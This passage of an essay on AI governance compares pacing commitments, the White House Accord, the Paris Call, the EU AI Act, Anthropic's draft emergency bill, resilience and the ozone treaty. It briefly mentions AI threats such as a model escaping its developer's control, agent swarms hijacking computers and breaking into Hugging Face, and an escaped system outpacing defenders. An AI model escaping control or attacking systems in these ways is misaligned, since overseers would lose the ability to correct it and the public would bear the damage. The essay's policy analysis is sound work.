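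Under the speed limit, a developer that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The wait would give people time to study a model before it influenced its successor, which addresses the worry that AI systems will build one another faster than anyone can check them.

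Anthropic will not wait that long on its own, but it has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. According to Landymore, Amodei said the delay was a precaution and not a response to a particular security incident.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes that the inadequacy of the 14-day wait "very nearly makes me speechless". He calculates that if six more generations of models remained before people lost control, the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days.

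Even this may be too generous, since a company's researchers keep making progress during the wait, with help from the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates and are very uncertain.

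The six-week postponement has less effect than the 14-day wait, even though it is longer. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Anthropic has postponed one training run but continued its research, so the run may benefit from better methods when it starts.

The 14-day wait probably does bind Anthropic, in that it would otherwise have used each new model for research straight away. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. But Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, when training has ended, and which work counts as improving future models. That last distinction is as hard to draw here as under California's bill.

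### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Both companies had already made broader promises that autumn. On 29 September, they were among six companies that joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

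The Accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House was also considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

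On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

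| Promise | What changes | Limit on capability | Who checks | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposal | Safeguards required before each threshold | Yes, but with no level | Nobody named | Proposal to other companies |
| Anthropic's wait | New models kept out of research on future models | None; a 14-day delay | Evaluators inside the company may be able to | The company's own promise |
| White House Accord | Safety teams, audits, board oversight | None | Outside auditors, once hired | Voluntary; the White House may make it binding |
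| Paris Call | Testing and incident warnings | None | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Voluntary |

An auditor hired under the Accord can check whether a company follows its own rules, but a company with weak rules could pass. The Accord might still become more useful than the Paris Call, because it has dates and a government that could turn it into law. Altman has also suggested that discussing perplexity could help the companies write the standards they promised. OpenAI's proposal lacks a numerical limit, which the January standards would supply if they set a minimum perplexity for models.

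### How earlier promises fared

OpenAI's leaders made a similar proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023. They suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, and wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on "the bounds and defaults" for AI systems. They did not know how to arrange such a decision but planned to experiment. Developers never agreed on a yearly limit. Three and a half years later, Altman and Brockman again leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

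Developers have also failed to keep some more specific promises. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the compute it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. In May 2024 it disbanded the team responsible, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received that share.

The same summer, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and openness. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The companies earned about half of the available points on average, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The method gives no credit for precautions that companies keep secret, so their actual record may be somewhat better, but outsiders can't rely on promises they can't check.

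Companies have also rewritten promises before they had to keep them. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its safety policy to let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival. In February 2026, TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* that Anthropic had given up its 2023 promise not to train more dangerous models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that it made little sense for one company to make such a promise while its competitors raced ahead.

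However, both companies have held back at some cost to themselves. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models in September after a security incident, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's six-week postponement could be expensive too. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. If all of that growth came from new models, a six-week delay would leave revenue at any later date about 16% lower than without the delay. The true cost is surely smaller, because customers also find new uses for existing models.

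Investors do not seem to have expected much damage. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. These episodes show that a developer will sometimes slow down without a law requiring it. But each company chose when to stop and could choose when to start again, and we cannot tell from either pause what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

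### Why rivals may break a limit they both want

A small example makes Kaplan's reasoning easier to assess. Suppose companies A and B agree on a limit that each can secretly break. A higher number means a better outcome for that company, and only the order of the numbers matters for now.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
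| **A breaks the limit** | A: 4, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A is better off breaking the limit in either case, and so is B, so they end up with 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company in this position can sincerely ask for a shared limit and still ignore it once everyone has signed.

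The outcome changes if the companies are as afraid of superintelligence as they claim. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build it than give up human control. A company that believed this might value racing ahead alone at only 2, because winning could mean losing control of the superintelligence. Each company then prefers to keep the limit as long as the other does.

Trust still matters in this version, because a company that keeps the limit while the other breaks it gets 0. If A thinks B will keep the limit with probability *q*, keeping it is worth 3*q* to A on average, and breaking it is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Keeping the limit is better only if *q* is above one half, so two companies that distrusted each other would both race, even if both were frightened.

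Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a related problem in Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will shame or tempt its rivals into adopting the same practices, which he calls a "race to the top". But a company has to stay near the front to have that influence, and its rivals speed up in response.

### What verification would change

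Verification alone could be enough for the frightened companies. If A can see that B is keeping the limit, *q* rises towards one, and A has no reason to break it. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would break the limit even if it were sure B was keeping it, so A must also face a penalty. Breaking the limit gains a company 1 point whatever its rival does. If the penalty is 2 points, inspectors have to catch more than half of all breaches to make cheating unprofitable.

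A company that catches its rival cheating can punish it without a fine, by abandoning the limit too. Suppose the numbers in the table are monthly and the agreement lasts two years. Two companies that keep the limit throughout earn 72 points each. If A cheats from the start and B finds out after two months, A earns 4 points in each of those months and 1 in each of the remaining 22, or 30 in total. If B takes 18 months to find out, A earns 78, which is more than it would have earned by keeping the limit.

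The threat no longer deters cheating near the end. A company that kept the limit for 22 months and then cheated for the last two would earn 74, because its rival would have no time to respond. For AI, the end might come when one company gains a lead that nobody can reverse. The temptation to cheat would then be strongest when models were most dangerous, so inspectors would have to find breaches within days or weeks.

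Amodei's embedded evaluators are the most practical proposal for checking whether developers keep their promises. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, describes outside teams with desks, badges and company laptops, nearly the same access as the company's own risk staff, and freedom to publish what they find. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could examine records of what a new model did in its first 14 days, or measure a model's perplexity on a secret test text. But if only Anthropic admits them, OpenAI learns whether Anthropic is keeping its promise without revealing anything about itself.

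Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. In September, Amodei asked the American government to mediate talks between companies or narrowly permit them.

Even perfect verification between American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors, whose best models are only months behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is much longer than the American lead, so he believes it would require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he would keep chip export controls and seems to expect more from an American slowdown.

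## How does setting limits compare with other ways of governing technology?

Governments rarely set a maximum for a new technology. An aircraft maker has to convince officials that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers, while anyone can launch a website but may have to answer in court if it harms someone. Neither system limits the number of aircraft or websites. People have proposed versions of both for AI, as well as rules that depend on how people use it, emergency powers to block a model, and better defences against attacks that prevention fails to stop.

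Nobody can currently prove that a more capable model will be safe, or that it will do serious harm, so the effect of a rule depends largely on who has to provide the proof. The model cannot be released if the developer has to prove safety, but it can be sold if the government has to prove danger. A limit mostly avoids this problem because an inspector only has to show, for example, that a data centre draws more power than the law allows, though legislators still have to justify the number they choose.

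### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Under it, governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, the Wingspread Statement of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Hans Jonas's rule of giving more weight to the bad forecast is close to this version.

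The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because holding back carries risks too. A country that blocked a model for fear of bioweapons might lose a vaccine that the model would have helped to design. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance, which is easier to apply, officials should compare the costs of acting and of not acting, keep their measures in proportion to the threat, and review them as new scientific evidence arrives.

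If researchers found a reliable way to prove that models are safe, a precautionary regulator would have no further reason to restrict them. But a cap on data centres' electricity use could stay in place, because safe models also use electricity.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems as they appear, through lawsuits, competition and social pressure. His main example is the commercial internet, which grew quickly because nobody had to ask permission to start a business on it.

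Accelerationists go further and treat delay as a harm. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen writes that if people hold AI back, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". O'Neill and colleagues describe a related movement, effective accelerationism, whose supporters want intelligence and energy use to increase each other without end. O'Neill and colleagues object that these supporters want to manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. This criticism applies more to Andreessen than to Thierer, who relies on courts as well as markets.

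Learning from mistakes works as long as people survive the mistakes and can undo them. A company can take down a bad website within minutes, but a developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. Thierer's exception for serious harm could cover such cases, but someone would need compelling evidence before the harm happened, and that evidence may not exist for a new kind of model.

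### Rules that depend on risk

The European Union's AI Act lies between these two positions. It bans a few uses, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and sets conditions for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

Under EU law, a general-purpose model faces extra rules if it poses "systemic risk". According to *Article 51* on the European Commission's website, officials presume that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B used about four times that amount, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly used nearly a hundred times as much. The threshold triggers closer scrutiny but does not cap training, so neither developer had to stop there.

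The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the classification stands unless the arguments are convincing. Below the threshold, the Commission has to show that a model belongs in the category. The developer's burden is therefore fairly light, since it has to argue for an exception but does not have to prove that the model is safe before selling it.

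Developers of these models also have to test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers they must consider, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Constantin points out that much of what Amodei asked Washington for in September was already law in Europe.

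These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year in turnover, 3% would be about $2 billion.

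The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, which were due to start in August 2026, because the technical standards that companies need were late. Rules for uses such as hiring, education and policing now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in already regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The same package of amendments added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission had reported the lack of such a ban in a May 2026 review, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026. The EU can therefore respond to evidence within months when the harm is plain and hardly anyone defends the use. It can change the compute threshold even more easily, because the Act lets the Commission adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve.

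The threshold needs those adjustments because increasingly capable models fall below it as algorithms improve, as they would with a fixed cap. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but only if it knows the model exists.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

A draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating among American legislators would let the government block a model only in an emergency. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that blocking a model would require a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

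Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the outside evaluators who test models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim quotes a critic who says the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

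The word "imminent" may matter more than the amounts. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is hundreds of times the draft's threshold, but a judge might not call a danger six months away imminent. A court could also decide that a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage is too small to qualify, even though the expected loss is $5 billion.

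Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said the thresholds came from California law and it was probably time to reconsider them. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz (2026) rejects the comparison in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* because a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. Mowshowitz would have the government block a suspect model first and argue afterwards.

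I find Mowshowitz's point persuasive, partly because the developer holds most of the evidence. The government would depend heavily on an evaluator the developer had chosen and could pay, though evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. An earlier proposal, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), contains a possible compromise in which an agency could impose emergency measures that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. Legislators could adopt that procedure whatever number of deaths or dollars they chose.

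The draft's rules would also be slow to adapt to new knowledge, because only Congress could strengthen them. The framework recommends a yearly review of which developers the rules cover, but Hashim reports that the draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

### Preparing for harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that rules for developers are the best place to start. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades because factories had to reorganise before they gained much from it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, they argue, people will have time to adapt, and governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

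Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it came from a marketing department or a thief. An email provider can check where the message came from and where its links lead, so its filter may stop attacks that no restriction on the model could. They also oppose keeping powerful models in the hands of a few companies, arguing that society would come to depend on those companies and that one leak could then do great damage because nobody else had prepared.

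Evidence that AI was spreading abruptly, or doing harm faster than defenders could respond, would weaken their case, and there is some. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and in 2026 a swarm of agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But spending on AI is a poor measure of how far hospitals or governments have changed their work, and people can learn from a break-in and repair the weakness.

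Anthropic's framework proposes resilience measures alongside rules for developers, and warns that disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take years to build and "cannot be stood up in a crisis". Better defences are useful whoever is right about AI, since hospitals need protection from human hackers too. But they would do little against a system that had already escaped human control and could find new weaknesses faster than people could fix old ones.

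### The six approaches compared

| Approach | What triggers action | What it restricts | Who has to prove what | What would change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | A quantity or capability reaches a set level | Everything above that level | Lawmakers justify the level; inspectors show that a developer passed it | New evidence about resources or human control |
| Precautionary principle | A plausible threat of serious or irreversible damage | The suspect activity, until the doubt is gone | In the strong version, the developer proves safety | Research that confirms or removes the threat |
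| Risk-based regulation (EU AI Act) | A listed use, or training above 10^25 operations | A few uses completely, others through conditions | The developer tests, documents and argues against its classification | Reviews of the listed uses and the threshold |
| Harm threshold (Anthropic's draft) | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | The release or use of one model | The government convinces a court | New evidence about the model; only Congress can change the threshold |
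| Resilience | A weakness in society's defences | Very little | Officials justify the cost of better defences | Harm that arrives too fast for defenders |
| Permissionless innovation | Compelling evidence of serious harm | Nothing by default | Whoever wants a restriction proves the harm | Serious harm that courts and competition fail to correct |

### A one-gigawatt data centre

Suppose a company plans a one-gigawatt data centre to train a model that it expects to outperform its last one. If the site has as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2, it would hold the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, these would perform about 5 × 10^20 operations a second. The training run would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about six hours and reach 10^27 in about 24 days.

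Under a system of limits, whether the company can go ahead depends on what the government has capped. Sanders's moratorium would forbid the site, which is fifty times the bill's size threshold. A cap of 10^27 operations per training run would permit the site, but the company would have to stop the run after about 24 days. Under a cap on data centres' total energy use, the company could build if it obtained a large enough share, perhaps by buying it from someone else. None of these limits would require anyone to show that the new model was dangerous.

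A precautionary regulator would ask an AI company for evidence of safety before training began. The company could offer test results from its previous model, but not from the new one, which doesn't exist yet, so a strict regulator would refuse. A more flexible regulator might let the company train in stages and continue only if tests at each stage found no sign of serious danger.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require the company to ask permission to build or train. If it wanted to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training would pass the threshold, which could be long before it switched on the computers. It could then release the model without approval, as long as it had done the tests and reduced the risks.

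Anthropic's draft also would not restrict construction, because a large facility and a plan to build a more capable model than last year's don't amount to an imminent catastrophe. An evaluator would examine the model once it existed. If the evaluator found that it could help someone make a bioweapon, the Commerce Department could go to court.

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, defenders would prepare during the company's construction work, which could take up to two years. In that time, a government could pay hospitals and power companies to repair their software, and the company might give security researchers early access so they could find weaknesses before criminals did.

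Thierer would let the company build, train and sell unless an opponent first made a compelling case against it. People the model harmed could sue. An accelerationist would probably object to the years the company might spend waiting for a grid connection. The other approaches leave ordinary planning and electricity rules in place, so neighbours could delay the site even where AI law did not.

### What limits catch and what they miss

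If fifty data centres like this one each trained models that passed every safety test, a court applying Anthropic's threshold would have nothing to block. But running at full power all year, the sites would use 438 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Of the six approaches, only a limit directly restrains total scale, which is why post-growth economists prefer caps to rules about individual products.

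A limit can also reduce harms that nobody has foreseen. A regulator who works from a list of dangers can only test for what is on the list, whereas a cap on training compute holds back all the abilities that more compute would have brought. For the same reason, it holds back abilities that people want. Under a cap of 10^27 operations, a company training a model to design antibiotics would face the same limit as one training a model to design cyberweapons.

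Limits on size also don't address how people use a system. A model that screens job applicants may need very little compute and still reject thousands of people because of their age or race. No realistic cap on data centres or training would stop it. The EU's rules for hiring systems will apply to such a model from December 2027, whatever its size.

A government can combine limits with the other approaches, since each covers some of what the others miss. The EU already uses a compute threshold to decide which models officials should examine. A legislature could add a cap at a much higher level of compute and also fund better defences. A cap is hard to combine with permissionless innovation, because it forbids some projects before anyone has shown that they do harm.

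### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful fixed limit on a technology. The treaty limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers had used in refrigerators since the 1930s because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. No safety test of that time would have detected their effect on ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone.

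The treaty first froze rich countries' use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then required them to cut it by half within about ten years. Later agreements required rich countries to phase out these CFCs completely by 1996, except for essential uses such as asthma inhalers, and gave developing countries until 2010. The world has since phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

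The Montreal Protocol's negotiators chose a quantity they could add up. They measured each country's use as production plus imports minus exports, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 does as much damage today as it did in 1987. AI has no unit this stable, because better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of computing can do.

Another advantage was that chemical companies developed substitutes, so people kept their refrigerators. Specialised AI could replace general-purpose models for some tasks, such as predicting protein shapes, but a company that wants the most capable general system has no substitute for building it.

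Governments also had less reason to cheat. No country gained an advantage over its rivals by damaging the ozone layer, and American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost even if other countries did nothing. A country that breaks a limit on AI might gain wealth and military power. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it makes verification much more important for AI.

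In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although production should have ended. They traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Satellites can similarly find a large data centre, but they cannot detect an improved training method.

AI most resembles CFCs in its supply. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and advanced AI chips also come from few suppliers. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Countries that refused an AI agreement could similarly lose access to chips. A fund paid for developing countries to switch from CFCs to other chemicals, and an AI treaty might offer them a guaranteed share of compute. The ozone treaty is therefore a much better model for limiting chips than for limiting research.

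Countries signed the ozone treaty before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They agreed to reassess the science at least every four years, and they tightened the limits as the evidence grew stronger. Legislators could likewise start early with AI and adjust the limits as they learn more, but they would need a faster timetable. If AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, there would be 39 times as much of it by a first review four years later. With the quarterly reviews in California's bill, it would grow by about 26% between reviews.
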